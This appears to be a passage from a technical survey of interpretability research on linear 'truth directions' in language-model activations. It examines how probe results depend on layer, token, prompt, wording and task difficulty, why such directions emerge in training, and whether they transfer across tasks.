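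But they tested each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched in the instruction-tuned version, so mixed results are to be expected there. A few layers later, the same model might have passed on all six topics. The effects of capability and depth may also be linked, if more capable models finish applying the negation in earlier layers. Llama-2-7B may be a different case, because its activations barely separated true statements from false ones on any topic except translation.

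Depth doesn't explain the failure that began this line of research, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, well past the point at which $t_P$ fades in Llama-3.1-8B. Their model was older, their sentences were more varied than the city templates, and they read the activations at the last word instead of the full stop, though they noticed little difference between the two in early tests. Any of these could matter. For simple statements in recent models, a single direction in the middle layers can work for both affirmative and negated sentences, sometimes even when the training set contains no negations. This doesn't show that one direction works for negation in general, since the evidence comes mainly from sentences in which "not" is the only complication.

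## How much does the direction depend on layer, prompt and wording?

The direction an estimator finds depends on the layer, token, prompt and set of sentences the experimenter chooses. Adding a question to the prompt can turn the direction by almost 90 degrees, even for sentences as simple as "The city of Paris is in France".

### Layer

Poulis and colleagues probed every layer of four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their nine tasks range from recalling one fact to keeping two counts.

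| Task | What the statement requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts | A conjunction of two F0 statements |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | A count over five cities | As F3, with a longer list |
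| F5 | Two counts over six cities | As F4, with a number for each of two countries |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

A logistic probe was fitted at each layer and tested on held-out statements from the same task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes for F0 to F3 became almost perfect in the early to middle layers, while those for F4, F5 and arithmetic did best in much later layers. F3 probably behaves like fact recall because a list of two cities needs no counting. The model can check whether both cities are in the country, as in F2.

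A probe fitted to one-operation sums at layer 25 separates right sums from wrong ones well. At layer 12, the AUROC for these sums is about 0.65, so a researcher who tested only that layer might conclude that the model barely represents whether the sums are right.

Studies choose their layer in several ways. Marks and Tegmark used activation patching, whose results may not carry over to other statements or prompts. Bürger and colleagues and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* used the layer with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance:

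$$R = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert \mu_- - \mu\rVert^2}{\text{Var}_+ + \text{Var}_-}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $\text{Var}_+$ and $\text{Var}_-$ are the variances within the true and false classes. If the classes have equal size and the same covariance $\Sigma$, the ratio simplifies to

$$R = \frac{\lVert \Delta\mu \rVert^2}{4\,\text{tr}\,\Sigma}$$

where $\text{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the total within-class variance over all dimensions. A probe's scores depend only on the variance along its own direction. Suppose all 4,096 dimensions have a variance of 1 and the class means are 4 units apart. The difference of means then has an AUROC of 0.998, although $R$ is only about 0.001. Doubling the variance in every other dimension would halve $R$ without affecting the probe. The ratio can therefore peak at a layer that has little irrelevant variation, even if truth is easier to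 read elsewhere. Poulis and colleagues also found that it peaks at different layers for different tasks.

Validation accuracy is another criterion. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) fitted a separate probe to each of the 1,024 attention heads in a 32-layer Llama model and used accuracy on several tasks to choose which heads to read. Accuracy on a single easy task would not have narrowed the choice much, since for F0 even the early layers whose probes reverse on negated sentences give nearly perfect results.

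The early and late directions also differ geometrically. For F0 to F3, Poulis and colleagues found that the direction changes sharply in the middle layers, rather than persisting in the residual stream from the layer where it first appears to the last one. Probes from late layers resemble one another but point in a different direction from those from early layers. The directions for harder tasks converge less clearly.

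### Token position

The last token can draw on the whole sentence, but *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* questions whether the model always carries the truth signal that far. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" has a truth value, so the paper expects the signal to appear there. Its method, sAwMIL, learns which tokens to read:

1. It treats each sentence as a bag of token activations and fits a support vector machine, a linear classifier with a wide margin. To recognise true statements, the classifier needs only one token in each of them to stand out.
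2. It labels the highest-scoring tokens as positive, provided they belong to the part of the sentence that completes the claim, and labels all others as negative.
3. It fits a second support vector machine to the individual tokens with these new labels.

The paper also shows that last-token probes give confident true-or-false scores to words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence has made a claim. This is a good reason not to run such a probe on every word of a text, but it provides little evidence about the probe's accuracy at the full stop, the only position it was fitted to. Marks and Tegmark's patching results suggest that the model does gather the relevant information at the full stop in short templated sentences. The objection is stronger for longer texts, where the claim may come well before the end.

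Averaging over tokens avoids having to pick one, but it can dilute the signal. Sadeghi and Becker compared using the last token with averaging over the answer (for TruthfulQA) or the whole review (for sentiment). Averaging lowered the AUROC for truthfulness but not for sentiment, perhaps because sentiment is spread throughout a review.

Averaging over an answer's tokens can increase or reduce the separation $d'$ between true and false answers, depending on which tokens carry the signal and how the noise is correlated across them. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and only the last two carry the signal. Averaging then reduces the gap between true and false answers to a fifth of its original size. If the noise is independent across tokens, its standard deviation falls to about a third, so $d'$ is 63% of its value at the last token. If all ten tokens carry the signal equally, averaging more than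 triples $d'$. If the noise is the same at every token, averaging doesn't reduce it, and $d'$ falls to 20% of its last-token value when only two tokens carry the signal.

### Prompt

Most studies give the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the truth directions under the two prompts were nearly orthogonal. For arithmetic and counting, the directions were more similar, but only in the last layers.

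By contrast, the directions found under different instructions agreed closely. One instruction was to say whether the statement was true or false, and another was to answer yes or no. The shared direction therefore probably doesn't just make the model write a particular word.

Several control prompts help to identify what causes the turn:

| Change to the prompt | Resulting direction |
|---|---|
| End with "Answer." instead of "Answer:" | Almost the same as with the colon |
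| Keep the question but drop "Answer:" | Close to the bare-statement direction |
| Replace the question with "Read the following sentence." | Mostly far from the bare-statement direction, though less so than with the question |
| Replace the question with "Green table running bright." | As above |

Much of the change in direction seems to come from reading the activation after "Answer", where the model is about to give a verdict. Marks and Tegmark also used patching to locate the verdict at the end of the prompt. Adding the question alone has little effect if the probe still reads the activation at the statement's full stop.

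Instructing the model to judge the statement does affect transfer between tasks. At layer 25, probes fitted to one-operation sums had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2 with bare statements and 1.0 with the instruction. Probes fitted to two-operation sums transferred weakly with bare statements but reached 0.96 with the instruction. An instruction worded specifically for arithmetic helped less. The two control prompts that replaced the instruction gave roughly the same transfer as bare statements, so extra words and a later reading position can't explain the improvement. Asking for a verdict may lead the model to represent the results of different tasks more similarly.

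That benefit depends on the model family. In the Gemma models, instructions mainly improved transfer from the counting tasks to simple facts. All these prompts ask for an honest verdict, but prompts that call for deception or a persona raise different problems.

Probes transferred unevenly between prompts. When Poulis and colleagues tested probes trained on bare statements on activations from the prompt with the question, accuracy dropped sharply at certain layers for F0 and F1, and by a large amount at all layers for F3 to F5. Arithmetic probes lost less accuracy even though their directions had also changed, so the angle between two directions is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a probe will lose.

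### Difficulty

At layer 25, a direction learned from simple facts works on negations, conjunctions and lists of two cities, but fails on longer lists. Training on two-city lists doesn't help. The F3 probe had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted to F4. Adding a third city lowered the AUROC of a probe fitted to the same task from about 1.0 to about 0.8, and a fourth and fifth made little further difference.

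Probe performance also drops sharply in arithmetic after one operation. Probes fitted to A1 do well on A1, much worse on A2 and worse still on A3. Probes fitted to A2 score below 0.65 on A3. With the question in the prompt, even a probe fitted to A3 reaches only 0.59 on held-out A3 statements.

The failures on F4 and A3 may have different causes. Poulis and colleagues argue that lack of ability can't explain the failure to transfer to F4, because a probe fitted to F4 can partly separate its true statements from its false ones. But that probe might also reach its AUROC of 0.82 by detecting whether the stated number is plausible, which would require the model to encode only a rough estimate of how many cities are in the country. A rough estimate would help less with sums, because the false results are within 10 of the correct ones. If the model never computes the answer to a three-operation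 sum, no probe can recover whether the stated result is right.

Comparing the probes with the models' own answers would have helped distinguish these possibilities, but Poulis and colleagues didn't do this. Harder statements were also longer, so length may account for some of the decline. Still, in all four models the probes transferred poorly to the harder factual tasks, with or without instructions.

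### Premises before a statement

Context can change whether it is reasonable to call a statement true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probes respond sensibly to context. One of their prompts starts with the question of when New York has its shortest period of daylight. It then labels a premise, such as "December is during the winter for New York", correct or incorrect, and ends by labelling one of the answers in the same way. The experimenters apply the probe at the full stop after this last label to score the answer, which they call the hypothesis.

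They fitted some probes to hypotheses alone and others to hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. They also replaced the real premises with scrambled premises, whose letters were swapped for random ones, and with unrelated premises. The last two columns below give the change in the probe's output that each of these substitutes causes, as a multiple of the change that the real premise causes. Ideally both would be 0.

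| Reading (Llama-2-7B, science questions) | Premises in training | Entailed hypothesis, premise "correct" | Entailed hypothesis, premise "incorrect" | Scrambled premise | Unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own output | – | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Difference of means | No | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
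| Difference of means | Yes | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

The probes respond to real premises in the right direction, even when they were fitted without premises. But scrambled premises can shift their outputs about as much as relevant ones do. The figures for unrelated premises probably overstate the problem, because the dataset's distractors are often on topic. For a question about visibility in fog, one distractor is the statement that clouds and dust block light. The figures for scrambled premises don't have this flaw. Both columns measure the size of a change regardless of its sign, so shifts that would cancel out on average still count as errors.

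On a second dataset, built from descriptions of pictures, two probes gave entailed hypotheses a higher average probability when the prompt described the premises as incorrect than when it described them as correct. For example, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" entails that the children are wet. The average rose from 0.67 to 0.75 for the logistic probe fitted without premises, and from 0.61 to 0.65 for the difference of means. Both probes seem to have responded more to the related content of the premise than to whether the prompt described it as correct, much as probes fitted to affirmative city sentences respond to the association between city and country.

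The unsupervised estimator depended even more on the training prompt. CCS often failed to converge on these data, so Schouten and colleagues introduced a variant, contrast-consistent reflection. It looks for a plane in which the activations of a statement's two versions, $x^+$ and $x^-$, are mirror images. If $\theta$ is a unit vector at right angles to the plane, the squared distance between $x^+$ and the reflection of $x^-$ is

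$$\lVert x^+ - x^- \rVert^2 + 4\,(\theta\cdot x^+)(\theta\cdot x^-)$$

Only the second term depends on $\theta$, so the method favours directions along which the two versions have large scores of opposite sign. On the science questions, its best accuracy was 63% when fitted without premises and 87% with them, while logistic regression reached 93% and 96%.

Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a probe was both accurate and unaffected by premises. They infer that the model's representation of a statement's truth without context is not fully separate from its representation of that truth in context.

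They also tested causal influence in Llama-2-13B by shifting the premise's activations along each direction and measuring the hypothesis again. Every shift had the length of $\Delta\mu$, unlike in Marks and Tegmark's comparison. Shifting an affirmed premise towards "false" lowered the measured probability of entailed hypotheses, by up to about 10 percentage points, and raised that of contradicted ones. The logistic direction had a smaller effect than the difference of means. But each direction was also used to measure its own effect, so this ranking doesn't show how the model's output would have changed.

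Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the effect of context geometrically in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they told the model to write a supporting or a refuting response and subtracted the activation before the false response from the activation before the true one. The difference vectors with and without context were nearly orthogonal in early layers and closest in the middle layers, around layer 15 in the Llama and Mistral models, but they never coincided. Context that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vectors further than context that agreed with it.

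These angles may not concern truth. Changing a statement's label from true to false would reverse both of its difference vectors and leave the angle between them the same, so Adarsh and colleagues would have obtained identical angles with random labels. Their results show how context changes the model's preparation to support or refute a statement, which may or may not involve whether the model represents the statement as true.

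### Typos, word order and translation

Most tests of robustness keep a probe fixed and change the data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, fitted a new probe to each altered dataset, so their results show how well true and false statements can still be separated after the change. They tested ten models on simple statements and on question–answer pairs from three benchmarks. Their alterations were:

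- one to five random typos
- stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters
- inverted word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- negation
- machine translation into French and Spanish

They did not test free paraphrases, because it is hard to automate paraphrases that reliably keep the meaning.

In Llama-3.1-8B, linear and non-linear probes both had an AUROC of 0.96 or higher on the simple statements. Their AUROC declined across versions as average perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds the text, rose, with standardised slopes of −0.43 and −0.46 respectively. Asking the model directly whether the statement is correct gave a steeper decline, with a slope of −0.64. Separation declined about as fast on benchmark questions that the model normally answers correctly as on the full set, so missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause.

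The size of these slopes is hard to interpret. For the non-linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports slopes on the same benchmark of −1.76 when comparing datasets and −0.53 when comparing all questions with those answered correctly.

Translation and negation did not fit the overall pattern. Translation lowered the AUROC without raising perplexity, while negation changed neither. A probe fitted to negated sentences works well, which supports the view that probes fitted to affirmative sentences fail on negated ones because of what they learned.

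Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is tied to familiar wording. But some of their alterations may also prevent the model from identifying what the sentence is about. A typo can make the name of an unfamiliar city unrecognisable, and inserting punctuation every five characters breaks most words into unusual tokens.

The choice of layer may also exaggerate the decline. The study used the layer that worked best on the original text, out of six tested, for every altered version, although a model might need more layers to interpret a garbled sentence. The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, had one of the steepest slopes, at −1.53, but the study tested none of its 80 layers between layer 28 and the last eight. The finding that larger models may be less robust needs to be checked in the skipped layers.

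### Poor estimates and changed representations

Fitting a new probe can help show why a direction stops working. If the old direction fails but the new one succeeds, as happens for simple facts when the prompt changes, the activations still contain the information. If the new probe also fails, as on three-operation sums, the information is probably missing from that layer and token, or not available in linear form.

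A new probe that succeeds may have a different direction even if the model represents truth in the same way. Logistic weights depend on the noise, which is likely to differ between a full stop and the word "Answer", so two logistic directions could be far apart even if $\Delta\mu$ were identical in both places. Poulis and colleagues used only logistic regression. Comparing the differences of means would show how much of the change in direction is due to noise. Sampling error is a less likely explanation, because the directions for different instructions come from the same number of statements and agree closely.

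Including premises in the training data halved the logistic probe's relative sensitivity to scrambled text, so part of that sensitivity seems to have come from estimating the direction from isolated statements. The rest may come from the model, whose own verdicts changed almost as much in response to scrambled premises as to real ones.

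## Why would a model build a linear truth signal at all?

Language models learn to predict the next token of ordinary text, without labels marking sentences as true or false. The truth direction still comes from training, since probes fitted to a network with random weights score close to chance. One explanation is that recognising an unreliable text helps a model predict how it continues. If a page says Rome is the capital of France, the model should be less confident that the page will name Spain's capital correctly.

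Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, use the name "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" for the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A similar idea appears in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), which proposed that models group writers with shared features into personas, and that these help to distinguish true statements from false ones. In Ravfogel and colleagues' version, the only clue to a text's reliability is whether its claims match what the model has memorised; they don't assume that truthful and untruthful writers use different words.

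### What the signal is worth

Each example in the simplified corpus has four tokens: a subject $x$, an attribute $y$, a second subject $x'$ and a second attribute $y'$. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random.

A model that ignores the first pair can do no better than give the correct second attribute a probability of about $\rho$. A model that checks the first pair can be certain of the second attribute in true examples and spread its bets in false ones. When there are many possible attributes, checking reduces the average loss on $y'$ by

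$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is one bit if half the examples are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The incentive in real text is probably much weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for co-occurrence of "certain-false" event mentions in 2,913 news articles with factuality labels. Of the mentions labeled as certain, about 2.1% were certain-false. Given one such mention, the chance that another mention in the same article was also certain-false was about 4.3%, about twice the base rate. In the simplified corpus, one false attribute guarantees that the example is false.

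The labels also measure something slightly different from falsehood. In annotation schemes of this kind, "certain-false" marks an event that the text presents as not having happened. The resignation in "The minister did not resign" can get that label even if the sentence is true. The figures therefore show that denied events cluster within articles, which is only indirect evidence that false claims do.

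### How one layer can check a fact

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a transformer with a single attention layer that averages over all the tokens so far. Each token has its own coordinate, and training changes only the matrix $W$ that determines what attention writes. Let $e$ stand for a token's input vector, $u$ for the output vector that makes a token more likely, and $g(x)$ for the correct attribute of $x$. After training, $W$ does roughly the following:

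$$W e_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)} \qquad W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

The coefficients are all positive. When "France" is followed by "Paris", the token "France" adds a prediction of "Paris" and subtracts "France". The token "Paris" adds "France", the subject it belongs to, and subtracts the prediction of "Paris". If the coefficients are equal, these terms all cancel. When "France" is followed by "Rome", nothing cancels, and the sum contains "Italy" and a prediction of "Paris", minus "France" and a prediction of "Rome". False pairs therefore leave a longer vector than true pairs.

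Before normalisation, a linear score cannot use a difference in length to separate true pairs from false ones, because any such score is the sum of a subject part and an attribute part. The scores of France–Paris and Italy–Rome therefore add up to the same total as those of France–Rome and Italy–Paris, so no threshold can put both true pairs above both false ones. If each subject and each attribute is equally common in true and false pairs, the difference of means is zero, and no other linear estimator can separate the classes either.

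The model's normalisation step, which divides each activation by its length, makes the signal linear. Suppose all four coefficients are 1. The activation also contains the current token and a marker for its position, each of length 1, and attention halves the sum of the two tokens' contributions. The activation then has length $\sqrt{2}$ for a true pair and $\sqrt{3}$ for a false one. Dividing by these lengths changes the position coordinate from 1 in both cases to 0.71 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones. On balanced data, the simplest estimator, the difference of means, recovers the signal because it points almost exactly along this coordinate.

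Normalisation also lets the model use the signal. It enlarges the rest of a short activation too, so the model's prediction of the second attribute is sharper after a true pair than after a false one.

### Memorisation first, separation later

The parts of $W$ appear in sequence. The model first learns to predict each subject's attribute, then to subtract the tokens it has seen, and finally to look up the subject from the attribute.

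The same order appears when training can change every parameter. With 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true examples, a one-layer model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. It then predicted the correct second attribute almost with certainty, even in false examples. True and false examples abruptly became linearly separable after about 7,500 batches, at roughly the same time as the model's confidence on false examples fell. A probe succeeded only on activations taken after the normalisation step and was at chance on those taken before it.

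Separation still emerged when 99.9% of the examples were true, but it took longer. When all the examples were true, it emerged in the version with fixed attention but not in these models. Without false examples, attending to the first pair doesn't improve predictions, so training doesn't push a model that can change its attention to do so.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained ordinary small transformers, with 2 to 9 layers, on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. Each model saw sentences about only one relation, such as where people work. Memorisation again came before linear separation.

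### Checks in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence from realistic training in saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on web text. They gave the model factual statements after contexts that were either entirely true or entirely false, and fitted a probe to tell the two kinds of context apart.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC for the truth of the context | Extra uncertainty after false context (entropy) |
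|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.759 | 0.329 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

Memorisation rises faster than the truth signal, but the two overlap, and the signal never appears abruptly. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because real models are exposed to new facts throughout training. In Pythia, the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and they found no evidence that normalisation creates it. The results therefore support the toy model's account of the incentive and, loosely, of the order of learning, but not its mechanism.

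In LLaMA3-8B, the correct answer to a statement about the language someone speaks was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding three times the difference-of-means vector to the activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. But all the sentences concerned the same relation, so the model may have learned from the prompt only that names were a poor guide to language, which wouldn't require a general representation of truth.

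### What the theory leaves out

Real text mixes many relations. France has a capital, a currency and an official language, so a model must identify which attribute a sentence is about before it can compare the stated value with the one it has stored. Ravfogel and colleagues explain how a truth signal could arise for one relation, but they leave transfer between relations to future work and so don't explain why a single direction would work for several.

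The toy model also gives each attribute to exactly one subject, whereas thousands of cities are in France. When subjects share an attribute, a model can't look up the subject from it, but the predicted attribute can still cancel the stated one, so false statements would still leave longer vectors. The toy model also omits negation, logical relations between facts, and errors more plausible than random ones.

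In the theory, "truth" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) removed this difference in frequency by training models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the total probability it assigned to that solution and all the possible errors. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would give it 50%. Smaller models showed no preference. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of every size showed no preference in the main experiments, though they favoured correct answers over those produced by one rule that corrupted only a single step.

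Krestnikov measured outputs rather than activations. Still, if training doesn't favour the truth over a consistent falsehood, a direction that reflects what the model learned from its corpus could score a widespread misconception as true.

### One axis or several

Vicidomini worked from the other end, taking apart the signal in 14 existing models from six families, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The method uses minimal pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Each pair gives one row of a matrix $D$, the activation for the true sentence minus that for the false one. The axis is the first right singular vector of $D$, which is the leading eigenvector of

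$$D^\top D = \sum_i d_i d_i^\top$$

Swapping the sentences in a pair changes $d_i$ to $-d_i$ but leaves the sum unchanged, so the method needs truth labels only to set the axis's sign.

The full stop makes the last token the same in both sentences, so any difference at that position must come from earlier tokens. Without it, the axis partly encodes the difference between words such as "star" and "planet", and the average gap in AUROC between the axis and a logistic probe shrinks from 0.094 to 0.016.

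Vicidomini interprets this gap as a measure of how far the truth signal spreads beyond one dimension. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B were:

| Data | Single axis | Logistic probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, often obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Both methods do much worse on obscure facts than on common ones. But the claim that the signal also spreads out as knowledge falls depends on the difference between 0.051 and 0.062, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.022 for a single AUROC. Comparing models adds little support. Vicidomini reports that within each family the gap narrows as the model completes more facts correctly. The published figures show this in the Llama models and among the larger Qwen models, but the gap widens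 slightly from the smallest Qwen model to the next, and in Gemma and Granite it widens as the model completes more facts. Over all 14 models, the correlation between the gap and the share of facts completed is only about −0.08, although that share isn't strictly comparable between families.

A larger problem is that the logistic probe also uses a single direction, so a gap between it and the singular vector shows that the singular vector isn't the best direction for classification, not that the classes need more than one. The gap may be large on mixed data because logistic regression can subtract noise, or because, as Vicidomini argues, the truth direction differs between kinds of fact.

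### Attention and feed-forward layers

Vicidomini also probed the attention and feed-forward (MLP) outputs of each block separately. In all 14 models, at the layer where truth was easiest to read, the attention output separated true from false statements better than the feed-forward output did. In Gemma-2-2B, the AUROC was 0.895 for attention and 0.815 for feed-forward. Attention did better partly because Vicidomini read the activation at the full stop, and only attention can bring information there from earlier tokens.

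After that layer, the feed-forward outputs point towards the false end of the axis. Vicidomini found that the depth of this reversal depends on the layer used to fit the axis, after first taking it to be fixed. An axis fitted to a block's output partly reflects what that block's feed-forward layer added, so the layer appears to increase the separation between true and false statements. When the axis is fitted before the feed-forward layer acts, attention mostly increases the separation and the feed-forward layer mostly reduces it, although one of the two mixture-of-experts models is an exception.

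Only some of these claims rest on interventions:

| Claim | Evidence | Causal test? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention carries the clearer signal at the best layer | Separate probes on the two outputs | No |
| Feed-forward layers after the best layer make truth harder to read | Switching them off for three blocks raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.21 in all nine models tested | Yes |
| They do this partly by writing against the axis | Removing only that component helped in 17 of 18 cases, by 0.014 on average; removing a random direction had almost no effect | Yes, but the effect is small |
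| The harm comes from what the feed-forward layer writes more than from which of its units are active | Freezing the content helped more than freezing the gates in six of seven models | Yes |
| The signal concentrates on one axis for well-known facts | Comparisons between datasets and models | No |

Switching attention off after the best layer usually lowered the AUROC, but this tests only whether attention maintains the signal once it has been built. The experiments measured only probe scores, so they don't show that the feed-forward layers make the model's answers less accurate. These layers also write information that later blocks use. In three models, removing the part of their output at right angles to the axis made truth harder to read downstream.

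The relative contributions of attention and feed-forward layers may be specific to this signal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) traced a direction that separates real entities from invented ones and found that feed-forward layers contributed 5.7 times as much to it as attention did.

### Why larger models do better

Marks and Tegmark found that probes transfer better in larger models. The method in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025), which reads truth from feed-forward layers, also performs better on larger models of the same family. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and reported weaker separation in the smaller ones.

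One possible reason is that larger models store more facts. In Ravfogel and colleagues' theory, a model can't check a claim against a fact it hasn't stored. Vicidomini's results on common and obscure facts fit this explanation. But memory doesn't easily explain why the truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were opposed in LLaMA-2-13B and aligned in the 70B model. The smaller model had the information but represented it less uniformly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract features, which describes this result better but doesn't explain its cause.

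Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that the cause may be competition for limited capacity between general circuits and shallow ones that the model learned earlier. In one test, they showed OLMo3 models obviously true and false claims, then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions. Accuracy rose and fell sharply between checkpoints, as the models switched between answering by what is true and by what sounds true. Across their tests, larger models generalised more often but still switched on harder tasks. This evidence comes from the models' answers, and nobody has shown that truth directions switch in the same way. If they do, comparing model sizes using one checkpoint of each could be misleading.

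### When an estimator should succeed

In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, the estimators succeed or fail together. No linear method works before the model has compared the stated attribute with the stored one. Afterwards, the difference of means is enough, provided the model has stored the fact and the probe is applied at a token with access to both subject and attribute. The theory also implies that false sentences earlier in a text should affect a probe's output on later ones. Schouten and colleagues measured a sensitivity to premises that is at least consistent with this.

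Vicidomini's account instead predicts that estimators will diverge. A single axis from paired differences should do nearly as well as a trained probe on familiar facts of one kind, but fall behind when the facts are obscure or mixed. The evidence is much stronger for mixed facts than for obscure ones. The prediction also matches the earlier contrast between templated statements and TruthfulQA. Isolating the effect of knowledge would require comparing the estimators on facts from one relation, split by whether the model can complete them correctly.

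## Does a direction found on one subject or task work on another?

A direction fitted to one kind of simple statement usually works on other kinds, but one fitted to a question-answering task often fails on another such task. Researchers disagree about why. Models may represent truth separately for each task, or they may have a shared direction that a single dataset is too narrow to reveal.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues fitted probes to ten datasets in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) and concluded that truthfulness is "skill-specific", meaning that probes transfer only between tasks that need similar skills. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues reached a stronger version of that conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). Armstrong and colleagues found in *Correctness Is a Direction* that the directions for different benchmarks are nearly at right angles.

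Others argue for a shared direction. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on 41 datasets at once and reached about 70% accuracy on kinds of task left out of training. Bao and colleagues trained on plain statements and reported transfer to exam and trivia questions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that directions from one dataset fail on others, but that training on several datasets fixes much of this problem. Ying and colleagues argue that general and specific directions coexist.

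These studies don't all measure the same thing:

| Study | Text that the probe scores | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | The model's own answers | 10 datasets, 4 models |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | 7 question-answering tasks, 3 models |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Mostly supplied answer options | 4 benchmarks, 5 models |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly supplied right and wrong answers | 49 datasets in 17 tasks, 3 models |
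| Bao and colleagues | Statements in training; statements, supplied answers and own answers in testing | 6 topics in training, 5 question-answering and summary datasets in testing |
| Cho and colleagues | Supplied answers | 5 datasets, 8 models in the transfer tests |
| Ying and colleagues | Supplied statements, plus own responses in tests of lying | 5 kinds of truth and several lying datasets |

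### Supplied answers and the model's own

The two studies that score only the model's own answers reach the most negative conclusions about transfer. The model's own wrong answers should be harder to tell from right ones, because the model assigned them enough probability to produce them, whereas a supplied wrong answer can be one it would almost never give.

Azizian and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from seven datasets and used another language model to judge the answers. Probes transferred among the three datasets that mostly test factual recall (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but less well between these and the biology questions or two sets of mathematics problems. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had one above 0.7.

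Calling directions with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 "orthogonal" overstates how different they are, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine that high.

A direction learned from statements carries some information about a model's own answers. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that a statement-trained probe rated more likely true than false. The share of right answers rose from 55% to 64%. The probe kept 80% of all the answers, which implies that it kept about 93% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones. If the scores are Gaussian with equal variances, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.78.

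Armstrong and colleagues saw no improvement in a similar experiment. They took a direction found on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and used it to choose among five answers the model had generated for each TriviaQA question. Accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, although picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have reached 46.7%. They attribute the result to the format, because generated answers are longer and more varied than the answer options used to find the direction.

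Bao and colleagues' filter can do better by rejecting answers to obscure questions, since most of those answers are wrong. Its success may therefore come partly from detecting hard questions rather than false answers. Detecting hard questions doesn't help in the other experiment, where the task is to choose among five answers to the same question.

### How far one task's direction carries

The strongest transfer from a single source comes from statements. Ying and colleagues built sets of true and false claims of five kinds:

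- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides."
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- **Logical:** "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- **Ethical:** a description of an action, followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong."

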